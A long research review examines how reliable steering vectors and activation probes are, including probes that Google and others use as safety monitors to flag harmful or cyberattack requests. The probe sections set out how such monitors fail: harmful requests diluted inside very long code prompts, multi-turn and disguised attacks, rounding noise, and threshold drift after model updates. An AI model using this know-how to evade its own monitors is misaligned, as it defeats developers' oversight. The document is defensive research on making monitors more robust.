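*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes the usual method for computing a steering vector. For a vector representing a preference for immediate rewards, Braun used 250 questions, such as a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. Braun ran Llama 2-7B-Chat on two copies of each question, one ending with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient one. The steering vector is the first copy's activation at layer 13 minus the second's, averaged over the questions.

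To test it, Braun added the vector to the activations on 500 new questions. The measure of success was how far steering raised the logit of the impatient answer relative to the patient one. (Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities.)

This recipe always produces a definite vector. The inverse problem arises when someone sees the behavior change and concludes that the vector is how the model represents impatience, because they are then using the outputs to infer an unknown internal cause.

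### The null-space argument

To first order, steering with v changes the logits in proportion to Jv, where J is the Jacobian. Adding any multiple of a null-space vector v₀ to v doesn't affect this change, since Jv₀ = 0. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* concludes from this that infinitely many vectors are equivalent and can't be distinguished by behavior alone.

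The algebra is correct, but it requires a suitable v₀ to exist. In Llama 3.1 8B, J has about 128,000 rows, one per token in the vocabulary, and only 4,096 columns, so its shape doesn't force it to have a null space. The normalization step before the output creates roughly one null direction per prompt, because it discards changes in the final activation's length. But J differs between prompts, and the theorem's definition of equivalence covers all of them, so v₀ must lie in every prompt's null space. If two prompts each have only one null direction and those directions differ, no v₀ works for both. The paper acknowledges the requirement but doesn't measure whether the null spaces overlap.

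An approximate version, that many vectors have nearly the same effect, is more plausible because Fernando and Guitchounts found that a few directions dominate the combined effect of Llama's layers.

### Do the tests support it?

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a steering vector v from 50 pairs of prompts, then steered with v alone and with v plus each of ten random unit vectors perpendicular to it. Classifiers scored the outputs on 100 new prompts. The mean difference between the two sets of scores was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Chance alone would produce about 0.11 if the two sets of scores were independent, so the tests detected almost no difference.

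They also compared v with the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the scores never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations.

Neither result shows that J has a nontrivial null space. Suppose J copies a pair of numbers unchanged, so that its null space contains only zero, and a classifier scores only the first number. Steering by (1, 0) and by (1, 1) then gives the same score but different outputs. A trait score is a single number, so for a given prompt it depends, to first order, on only one direction in the 4,096-dimensional space. A random unit vector typically has a component of about 1/64 along that direction, so steering with it would barely change the score whether or not J had a nontrivial null space.

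The lengths of the vectors also matter. The random vectors had length 1, but the paper doesn't give the length of v. If v had length 10, adding a perpendicular unit vector would change its direction by less than 6 degrees. Such lengths are common. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports steering vectors with lengths from 2.4 to 149 for ten concepts in the small model Gemma-2-2B.

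Similar scores also mean little unless steering with v clearly changed them. The paper states that its vectors reliably shift behavior but gives no effect size relative to unsteered outputs. If v moved a trait by only 0.2 standard deviations, a difference of 0.12 would be more than half the effect.

The comparison with the principal component adds to this doubt. A principal component has no preferred sign, and reversing it should reverse its effect on the trait. The paper doesn't describe how the signs were chosen, and three of the ten cosines are negative, so they can't have been chosen to match v. If the signs were random and both vectors had strong effects, there would be about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the effects agreed in all ten cases. The agreement would be unsurprising if neither vector had much effect.

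An appendix reports a more informative test, in which the added perpendicular vector was as long as v. Adding it moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as steering with v had, whereas a null-space vector wouldn't have moved them at all. Replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved the logits farther still, which the researchers stress, but this follows from geometry. If every vector moves the logits by a distance of 1 in an unrelated direction, adding a vector moves them by 1 and replacing one vector with another moves them by √2. The ratio of the first distance to the second is 0.71, and the measured ratios for Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, as the same calculation predicts when v moves the logits more than a random vector does.

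The paper estimates that the null space fills 86% to 94% of the activation space, though the ranks it reports imply 93% to 99%. The estimate comes from the covariance of activations on 200 prompts, and 200 activations can vary in at most 199 directions. At least 95% of Llama's activation space would therefore look empty whatever the model was like. The covariance also shows only where activations vary, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't verify that the remaining directions are the ones later layers ignore.

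### Different vectors that do work

Braun's experiments are better evidence for non-uniqueness because they include a comparison with no steering. Braun computed vectors for 36 behaviors using seven types of prompt, some of which added instructions or worked examples. Cosine similarities between vectors for the same behavior from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Averaged over the behaviors, the vectors from every prompt type shifted the answers in the intended direction, and no type was clearly better than the others.

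The average effect of steering therefore doesn't identify a unique direction. But the vectors weren't interchangeable, because they often had different effects on individual questions. For some pairs of prompt types, one vector tended to work well on the questions where the other worked badly. The null-space theorem describes vectors that produce the same output on every prompt, which is a much stronger condition than having similar average effects.

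Steering vectors that are perpendicular to one another can all work because each has a component along the same direction. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, 100 mutually perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 0.1 with the one direction that drives a score. Each has the same first-order effect on the score as a vector one-tenth as long along that direction. The success of many different vectors is therefore compatible with the model using only one direction.

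Controls can show that the choice of direction matters. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) count a concept as steerable only if it meets three conditions. For example, a vector for Paris must make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, a vector for Tokyo must do the reverse, and random vectors must do neither. They tested 24 concepts in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They chose the layer and steering strength using other concepts, and 71% to 100% of the 24 passed, depending on the model.

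With a fixed layer and strength, the pass rate ranged from 25% to 88%. Wu and colleagues also found that the unscaled vectors were 12% to 27% as long as the activations, depending on the model, so the same nominal strength can produce quite different interventions. They recommend setting the strength as a fraction of the activation's length, which would also have made the tests with perpendicular vectors easier to interpret.

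### Predicting which behaviors can be steered

A steering vector that works on average can still fail often. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of Braun's test questions, depending on the prompt type. For individual behaviors, the share ranged from 3% to 50%.

Two properties of the training activations predicted how steerable a behavior was. The first was how closely the activation differences within individual pairs aligned with their average. For the most steerable behaviors, a typical difference was about twice as long as the average vector, which corresponds to a cosine of roughly 0.5 between them. For the least steerable, it was more than four times as long, so most of each difference canceled out in the average. The second was how well the two classes separated along the steering vector, measured as the distance between their means divided by their spread.

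The average vector was stable, even though it described many individual cases badly. For most behaviors, the average over 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the average over 500 pairs.

Adding instructions to the training prompts made the differences agree much better. With these instructions and without the answer letter at the end, ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 for most behaviors. But steering did not become more reliable. Agreement is useful for ranking behaviors, but increasing it by rewording the prompts doesn't fix the underlying problem, which Braun suspects is that many behaviors don't correspond to a single direction. These results come from one model and multiple-choice questions, so they may not extend to free-form text.

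Billa's predictor uses the model's own output step to convert an activation from an earlier layer into token scores, then checks whether the correct answer scores highest. Billa tested this on 24 concepts with two possible answers each, such as Europe and Asia. The highest accuracy at any layer predicted how much steering could raise the probability of the target answer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models.

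Part of this correlation comes from concepts for which both numbers are close to zero. Among concepts with accuracy above 10%, the correlation was about 0.5 in two models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three. The predictor and the outcome also both depend on the score of one answer token, so some relationship is expected. It is less clear that the method would work for a trait such as politeness, which no single token expresses.

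Billa also found that accurate probing doesn't imply successful steering. On five groups of factual and word tasks, a linear probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering at early layers had no effect. Billa explains that a probe with 2,304 inputs can always find some direction that separates the classes. But the accuracy was measured by cross-validation, so the probe must also have found information that generalized to other prompts, and a monitor could use that information.

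The geometry of a sparse autoencoder gives some indication of which of its directions will need more strength to steer a model. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest strength at which each direction raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Directions with many similar neighbors tended to need less strength, with a rank correlation of up to −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B. The correlation was much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, at −0.16 to −0.27, and the geometry hardly predicted the actual strength needed in any model.

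Khan and colleagues suggest that adding one direction also activates neighboring directions, which may also promote refusal. If so, the directions that are easiest to steer with are also among the hardest to tell apart by their effects. The experiment didn't measure side effects, so the low strength required doesn't show the intervention is precise.

### When steering fails

Billa measured instability directly by adding random vectors to the activation, each 1% of its length, and dividing the resulting change in the logits by the vector's length. Layers with high perturbation sensitivity by this measure tended to respond poorly to steering, with a rank correlation of −0.71 across layers and tasks.

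This correlation may largely reflect depth. Steering worked best in late layers, and for arithmetic the sensitivity fell from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24. Activations tend to grow with depth, so adding a vector of fixed length changes them proportionally less. This lowers the measured sensitivity even if the model responds equally to the same proportional change. Billa corrected for depth when testing the accuracy-based predictor but not when testing sensitivity.

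Billa also sorted failed prompts into clusters using five measurements of each prompt. The shares below are ranges across three groups of tasks.

| Failure type | Share of failures | Typical features |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | The activation has a negative component along the steering vector |
| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | Measurements match those of successful prompts; the correct token ranks second to fifth |
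| Chaotic regime | 10–27% | High perturbation sensitivity; the activation is far from the average |
| Low engagement | about 10% | Low perturbation sensitivity; small component along the steering vector |

Only the chaotic failures look like the amplification of small errors, and they account for at most 27% of the total. Billa attributes the most common type to missing knowledge in the model, but a negative component could also mean that the prompt started too far from the target for the chosen strength. The clusters overlap considerably, so the boundaries between the types are approximate.

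### Can constraints make the direction unique?

The simplest constraint is to choose the shortest vector that has the desired effect on the outputs. As in Tikhonov regularization, penalizing length removes any null-space component and leaves one answer. But the answer is unique only because of the penalty, and a shorter vector isn't necessarily closer to what the model uses.

Sparsity is a stronger reason to prefer one set of directions. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) use pairs of texts that differ in some concepts but not others. They train an autoencoder to reconstruct the difference between the two texts' activations, using as few learned directions as possible for each pair.

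Suppose a third of the pairs differ only in language, a third only in grammatical gender, and a third in both. With one direction for each concept, a pair needs 1.33 directions on average. If the autoencoder instead learns one direction for language and another that mixes language with gender, a pure change of gender needs both directions, because the first must cancel the language part of the second. The average rises to 1.67, so the sparsity constraint rules out the mixture.

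Joshi and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the method recovers the true directions except for their order and scale. The proof assumes that the model encodes concepts linearly, that the directions of the concepts that vary are linearly independent, that no two concepts always change together, and that the sizes of the changes vary continuously. It also assumes that the researcher knows how many concepts vary and how many change in an average pair.

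On Gemma-2-2B, the learned directions matched labeled concepts well for simple word pairs, with scores of 0.89 to 0.91 out of 1. When two concepts were correlated, the learned directions scored 0.90, compared with 0.58 for an existing sparse autoencoder. The advantage was smaller on realistic text. For refusal, the learned directions scored 0.62 and the autoencoder 0.61, a difference well within the variation between runs, while a linear probe with access to the labels scored 0.90.

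This kind of uniqueness is compatible with the null-space argument. The method uses differences between activations, so it can identify how activations change when a concept changes. Sparsity gives a reason to choose one vector among equivalent ones, but the others still work.

Some evidence suggests that the chosen vectors also transfer better. Joshi and colleagues learned a vector for turning English into French from words for occupations, and it worked better on household objects than vectors from ordinary sparse autoencoders. They judged this by how closely the steered activations resembled those of real French words, not by the text the model generated. In a separate test on generated text, their vector for gender produced female pronouns at a lower steering strength than an existing autoencoder's did. They didn't report how often steering moved individual prompts the wrong way, so it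 is unclear whether a unique direction would fix the unreliability that Braun found.

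## Probes under serving conditions and in deployment

A deployed model's activations can differ between runs on the same text because servers round numbers differently from one run to the next. These differences almost never change a probe's classification. Probes fail much more often when users write texts unlike the training examples or when the developer updates the model, and most of those failures have causes other than ill-conditioning.

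### Why the same prompt gives different activations

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how the order of addition affects a rounded sum, using 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16. Between 1 and 2, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/128, or about 0.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In float32, both orders give the same result.

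Graphics processors split the long sums in a language model into parts, compute the parts in parallel and then combine them. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42* that how a processor splits a sum depends on the shape of its input, which includes the number of requests in the batch. Servers batch requests that arrive at the same time, so the order of addition for a given prompt can change with server load, but it does not depend on the content of the other requests. Willison (2025) quotes a post by Horace He on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, that attributes the variation in output at nearly all model services mainly to changing load.

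Servers could use the same order of addition for every batch size, but this is slow. In tests by Gond and colleagues, a matrix multiplication routine of this kind was 63% slower than the standard one. Running 11 simultaneous requests this way reduced the output from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their system generates text at full speed, then recomputes it in groups of a fixed size and replaces any tokens that don't match, but only for requests that need reproducible answers.

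### How large is the noise?

Khatri ran three models in three number formats with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16. The table shows how far the activation at the last prompt token typically moved, as a fraction of its norm, when only the batch size changed.

| Model | float32 | float16 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0.17% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 0.13% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.00005% | unusable | 0.49% |

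Float16 keeps three more binary digits than bfloat16, so its rounding errors should be 2³ = 8 times smaller, which matches the table. But it can't represent numbers above 65,504, and Gemma's activations exceeded this limit, so the results were not valid numbers. In bfloat16, changing the batch size moved Gemma's activations slightly more than switching from float32 to bfloat16 did.

The noise had no consistent direction. Changing the batch size from 4 to 16 moved activations about as far as changing it from 4 to 8, whereas a steady push in one direction would have moved them farther. Each batch size therefore acts like a new random draw. Relative to the activations, the noise grew by a median factor of only 1.01 per block. In the deeper blocks it was typically about 1.6 times as large as in block 3, far less than the exponential growth that worst-case bounds allow.

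Khatri also compared the noise with the natural variation between texts, along the 50 directions in which activations vary most. The noise tended to be larger where the natural variation was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.88. It is therefore present in the directions that probes are likely to use. But the pattern is encouraging for probes that put large weights on narrow directions, because they are fragile mainly when noise doesn't shrink along with the natural variation. The evidence is incomplete, because a rank correlation doesn't show that the two shrink in proportion, and the comparison left out the thousands of narrowest directions.

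### How often do verdicts change?

Khatri trained 768 probes, either logistic regressions or small neural networks, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and spam from ordinary text messages. Each probe was trained on activations at batch size 4 in one number format, then tested on activations from the other configurations. Khatri counted changed classifications by running the same probe on activations from two runs of the same text.

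The probes took activations either from the last prompt token or from a token the model generated afterwards. The table groups texts by whether the two runs generated the same tokens, as far as one can tell from Khatri's records at four positions.

| Token the probe uses | Changed verdicts, all texts | Same generated tokens | Different generated tokens | Average change in accuracy (percentage points) |
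|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

At the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed. When only the batch size changed, the rate was 0.14% in bfloat16 and 0.018% in float16. In float32, changing the batch size changed no verdicts in 201,960 comparisons across all four positions.

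The rates are higher for generated tokens because the text itself can change. When two possible next tokens have nearly equal scores, rounding can decide which one the model picks, and everything it generates afterwards may differ. In bfloat16, a new batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of texts, and 25% of the pairs differed by the 20th token. The probe then classifies a different text, so a different verdict isn't necessarily an error. The probes were about as accurate on these texts as on the others. Across all combinations of batch size and number format, 12.5% to 15.8% of the verdicts on these texts changed. The amount of rounding noise therefore determines how often the text changes, but has little influence on how often the verdict changes once the text has.

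The 25% figure may be too high for ordinary chat. Khatri gave the models reviews and messages to continue, without a chat format, so many continuations may have been about equally plausible. When Gond and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on chat conversations with and without batching, the outputs usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, then diverged quickly.

Rounding is more likely to change the text of longer outputs. Yuan and colleagues ran a reasoning model on competition mathematics problems under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. In bfloat16, the standard deviation of its answer length on the same problem was typically about 9,000 tokens. A monitor that checks the model's reasoning could therefore receive very different texts for the same prompt.

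Khatri suggests either generating text with a fixed order of addition or running the finished text through the model again in a fixed configuration before applying the probe. The second option makes the probe's result for a given text reproducible, but the model may still generate a different text next time.

### Why accuracy hides changed verdicts

Accuracy depends only on the number of correct verdicts, so it can stay nearly the same when individual verdicts change. If 28 of 1,000 verdicts change between two runs, 15 from right to wrong and 13 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points.

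In Khatri's results, 6,671 verdicts changed in one direction and 6,813 in the other at the 20th generated token. Accuracy moved by 0.31 points on average, about a ninth of the share of verdicts that changed. For users, this means a service might block a request one day and allow it the next, even though its overall error rate stays the same. Khatri therefore recommends reporting how often individual verdicts agree between runs.

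On the same prompts, the same change of batch size in bfloat16 changed 2.1% of the model's next-token choices but only 0.14% of the probe's verdicts, a 15-fold difference. A probe's verdict changes only if noise moves a text across its decision boundary, and most texts in these tests were much farther from the boundary than the noise moved them. The model's next token is the one with the highest of more than 100,000 scores, and the top two are often almost tied, so a small change can reverse their order. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

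The 15-fold difference probably depends on the task, since sentiment and spam are fairly easy to classify. Safety monitors make harder distinctions and usually must keep false alarms very rare, so more of the relevant texts may lie close to the threshold. Batches of 4 to 16 are small for a busy service, and the models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters. The counts of changed verdicts cover only the final layer. Khatri trained each probe once, so the results don't show whether retraining it from a different random start would change more verdicts than rounding does.

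Shire and Kim (2026) studied a harder task in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. When they ran the same version of Mistral-7B on two types of graphics processor, the activations differed at 16 of 17 layers, but the false-alarm rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value. This supports Khatri's conclusion, although the overall false-alarm rate, like accuracy, can stay the same even when the classifications of individual prompts change.

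### When a few characters or one word matter

Small edits to a text can disturb activations much more than rounding does. *Latent Undertow* (2026) cites an estimate that over 40% of real inputs to language models contain typing errors or grammatical mistakes. A typing error strongly rotates the activation at the affected token, but the disturbance mostly disappears within a few tokens. A probe that reads a single position can therefore give a wrong result, though reading a few tokens later largely fixes this. That fix is unavailable to a probe on the last prompt token if the error comes at the end of the prompt.

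A probe can also depend too heavily on particular words. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which a model's answer could cause significant harm. Their probe flagged a question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not the same question without the word "emergency". The change apparently came from the probe learning to rely on a word that occurs more often in dangerous situations, rather than from instability. More training examples with harmless uses of "emergency" might therefore help, but computing the activations more precisely wouldn't.

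### From synthetic examples to real conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained these probes on activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, using examples generated by GPT-4o. They then tested the probes on six other datasets, most of which contained text written by people. The datasets included medical notes, posts about mental health and requests to an AI assistant.

The mean AUROC was above 0.91, so a random high-stakes text had a better than 91% chance of scoring higher than a random low-stakes one. But with a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes texts, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model tested. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that such a probe shouldn't be used alone where false alarms affect users, but could select cases for a closer check. Their test may also be somewhat too easy, because GPT-4o labeled both the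 training texts and the different texts used for testing.

Adding 32 labeled examples from the new kind of text improved the probes. With more of these examples, they outperformed Llama-3.3-70B prompted to act as a classifier. This suggests that the activations contained information that the original probes had not learned to use.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap between two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K. A standard probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.63 on GSM8K, where 0.5 is chance. A probe that describes each activation by its relation to a set of reference examples reached 0.75, also without labels from GSM8K. But on a task involving harmful content, this method did no better than a standard probe.

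### Very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues studied a more extreme change while developing probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code. The researchers made the harmful long prompts by placing harmful requests before, after or within similar collections of code.

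| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Probe found by AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% |
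| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The average fails because the tokens of ordinary code far outnumber those of the harmful request. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a request scores 5, each token of code scores −1 and the threshold is 0. The request alone averages 5, but with 900,000 tokens of code around it, the average falls to −0.9993, below the threshold. Averaging makes a probe tolerant of disturbances at single tokens, but for the same reason the probe can barely detect an attack that occupies a tiny part of the prompt.

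An attention probe computes a weighted average, with larger weights on tokens that it has learned to treat as important. This wasn't enough to make up for the length of the prompts. (The paper's text describes the problem as too many false alarms, but its results show missed attacks and no false alarms on long prompts.)

A MultiMax probe has several scoring heads and adds up the highest token score from each. Ordinary text therefore can't dilute a high score, but a longer prompt is more likely to contain harmless tokens that score highly by accident. If one in every 100,000 harmless tokens scores high enough to trigger the probe, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens causes a false alarm about 1% of the time. A harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens contains nine such tokens on average and almost always causes a false alarm. The 82% false-alarm rate is for a version with 20 heads; another version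 had a rate of 8%.

The rolling attention probe moves a ten-token window along the prompt, computes a weighted average within each window and uses the highest average as its score. Averaging reduces the influence of a single odd token, but a short harmful passage can still determine the score. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly revises programs, tried about 2,500 probe designs and independently found some that resembled MultiMax.

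Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because activations for up to a million tokens per prompt don't fit in the processors' memory. The redesigned probes achieved similar overall results when trained only on short prompts. However, the rolling attention probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Error rates were also high for deliberately disguised attacks.

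### Cost and deployment

Kramár and colleagues summarize performance with an error rate that gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. This rate was 2.6% for the rolling attention probe and 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cost more than 10,000 times as much to run.

The best results came from a cascade, in which the probe decides clear cases and a language model decides those with intermediate scores. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either classifier alone. A cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, although the uncertainties are large and overlap. A cascade also helps with rounding noise, which mainly affects verdicts near the threshold. It helps less when the probe's score is wrong but far from the threshold. In the averaging example, the long attack scores almost the same as pure code, so a cascade would be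 unlikely to send it to the language model.

According to Kramár and colleagues, these findings informed the probes Google has deployed in public versions of Gemini. Some of the harmless test prompts came from real traffic, after Google had removed personal information. But the error rates were measured on prepared test sets, which may differ from the traffic a live monitor receives. Khatri also cites work at Anthropic as an example of probes in production.

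### When the model changes under the probe

A deployed probe may also stay in use after the model it was trained on is replaced. Shire and Kim tested this with public models. They trained probes on one version, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied the same probe and threshold to the next version. In the worst case, moving from the base Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version raised the false-alarm rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911.

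The AUROC can stay almost constant because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same but many more prompts exceed the threshold. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a Gaussian distribution with a constant spread, a rise of 1.3 standard deviations increases the false-alarm rate from 1% to 15%.

A model update can also make a probe miss more harmful prompts. Between two instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, the share that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUROC.

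Shire and Kim counted a monitor as damaged if its false-alarm rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. This happened in eight of nine tests in the first part of the study and three of nine in the second. The first part mostly compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, a larger change than many updates to a running service. The second part covered post-training steps and updates from one instruction-tuned model to another, so it is probably closer to ordinary maintenance. But the two parts also used different prompts and input formats, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference.

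The repair is simple when the scores keep their order. In all nine tests in the first part, Shire and Kim restored the intended false-alarm rate by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and choosing a new threshold, which requires no new labels. A check based on the mean and spread of these prompts' scores detected 92% of damaging changes across layers in the first part, while a check based on AUROC detected only 2%.

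### Why a new kind of text isn't a conditioning problem

Moving from short to long prompts raised an averaging probe's share of missed attacks by about 85 percentage points. Rounding changed 0.076% of verdicts at the prompt, which is more than a thousand times smaller. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and a changed verdict isn't necessarily an error, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

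The causes also differ. Rounding shifts an activation away from its value in exact arithmetic. When a user submits a million tokens of code, the activations may be correct, in which case the probe has no error to amplify and its wrong verdict comes from a rule it learned on other texts. In Khatri's tests, switching to float32 removed every verdict change caused by batch size, but it would barely help an averaging probe that misses long attacks.

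The attention probe provides the clearest evidence. Training it on both long and short prompts, instead of only short ones, reduced the share of long attacks it missed from 87.9% to 1.3%, with the same probe design and language model. The activations must therefore have contained the necessary information in a form this kind of probe could use. If the model had compressed the difference between attacks and ordinary code until it was lost in noise, new training examples could not have recovered it.

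A badly conditioned fit can make a probe more sensitive to shifts in the average activation, such as those caused by a new kind of text or an updated model. If the probe has very large weights on low-variance directions, even a small shift along them can change its output substantially. Stronger regularization reduces this risk, but the probe still can't learn a distinction that was missing from its training examples.

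## Tests with adversarially chosen inputs

A few users will search for inputs that mislead a monitor. To test how much such a search can achieve, researchers limit how far an input may change and look for the change that moves a reading most. They have altered readings drastically in image models and language models, often without changing the model's prediction. However, a large change in a reading is a sign of ill-conditioning only if the activation moved very little, and few of the studies on language models measured how far it moved.

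### Saliency maps that change while the prediction stays the same

The first tests concerned saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects an image classifier's score. The simplest kind is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, changed the pixel values of 512 correctly classified photographs by at most 8 on a 0 to 255 scale, without changing any of the predicted labels. In one example, the classifier still recognized a truck, but the map now highlighted a cloud above it.

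Even random changes of this size left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in place, although the maps kept their overall shape. Deliberately chosen changes did far more damage. They also disrupted influence functions, which identify the training images that most affected a prediction, leaving on average only two of the top five images in place.

Ghorbani and colleagues explain this with the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the score. A small input change δ changes the gradient by about Hδ. A linear classifier has a Hessian of zero, so its map never changes. In a deep network, the input directions that most affect the map tend to be nearly perpendicular to those that most affect the prediction, so either can change without the other.

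The paper also points out that each map correctly gives the network's sensitivity at its own image, and that this sensitivity differs between two images that look identical. On this account, the fragility is in the network rather than in the method used to read it.

### The curvature explanation

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that a small change to an image can turn its explanation map into almost any other. They altered a picture of a dog so slightly that it looked the same, but its map became that of a cat. The manipulation worked for six explanation methods. In tests on 100 images per method, no classification changed, and the network's outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

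Their explanation is geometric. All images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. The gradient points the same way everywhere on a flat surface, but on a sharply curved one, a short step turns it through a large angle while the score stays constant. For example, a step of 0.1 turns the perpendicular by about 0.6 degrees on a circle of radius 10 and about 57 degrees on a circle of radius 0.1.

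Dombrowski and colleagues proved a bound for networks built from the softplus function, log(1 + exp(βx))/β. This is a smooth version of the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If n(p) is the gradient at image p, scaled to length 1, then for a nearby image q with the same score

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ βC × d(p, q),

where d is the length of the shortest path along the surface and C depends on the network's weights. The bound requires the gradient to stay away from zero. ReLU has a kink where the curvature is infinite, and lowering β rounds off the corresponding bend in softplus.

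This suggests leaving the classifier unchanged and using softplus, with a β of about 1, only to compute the map. Doing so largely restored the original maps, and the smoothed maps were also much harder to manipulate directly. Averaging the maps of 10 to 50 noisy copies of an image had a similar effect but took more computation.

A saliency map is a derivative, so a tiny ripple can change it completely, just as it can change the slope of a measured curve. Smoothing is a form of regularization and has the usual drawback that the smoothed map describes a slightly different function from the one that makes the prediction. A linear probe doesn't differentiate the network to get its score, so the argument from curvature doesn't apply to it directly.

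Later researchers made the network itself smoother. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) points out that stacking softplus functions makes their output grow without limit. With β = 1, an input of zero becomes 0.69 after one function and 1.10 after two. The paper's version of softplus corrects for this, and training penalizes large β. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) reports that training networks on adversarially altered images of handwritten digits made the maps much more stable with little effect on accuracy. According to *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019), networks whose predictions resist attack generally have more interpretable maps, however they became robust. These results fit the view that much of the instability was in the networks.

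### Sparse autoencoders and one-token changes

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, ran comparable tests on language models. They call an SAE robust if texts with similar meanings activate similar sets of directions and texts with different meanings activate different sets. (For failures of the second kind, *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the term "blind spots", meaning changes to which the SAE responds too weakly.)

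Nobody can measure distance in meaning directly, so Li and colleagues count changed tokens instead. They assume that the distance in meaning is always between L₁ and L₂ times this count, where L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. This assumption is useful only if the constants are fairly close together. But changing "approved" to "denied" alters the meaning far more than replacing a word with a synonym does, and both count as one change.

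The four scenarios combine two choices. The search pushes the reading either away from that of the original text (untargeted) or towards that of a specific unrelated text (targeted), and it aims at either the whole set of active directions or a single one. The tests used Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion, on texts mostly 5 to 30 tokens long. The search could replace or add only one token. Results are averages over all positions in the text, so they don't depend on finding the most vulnerable one.

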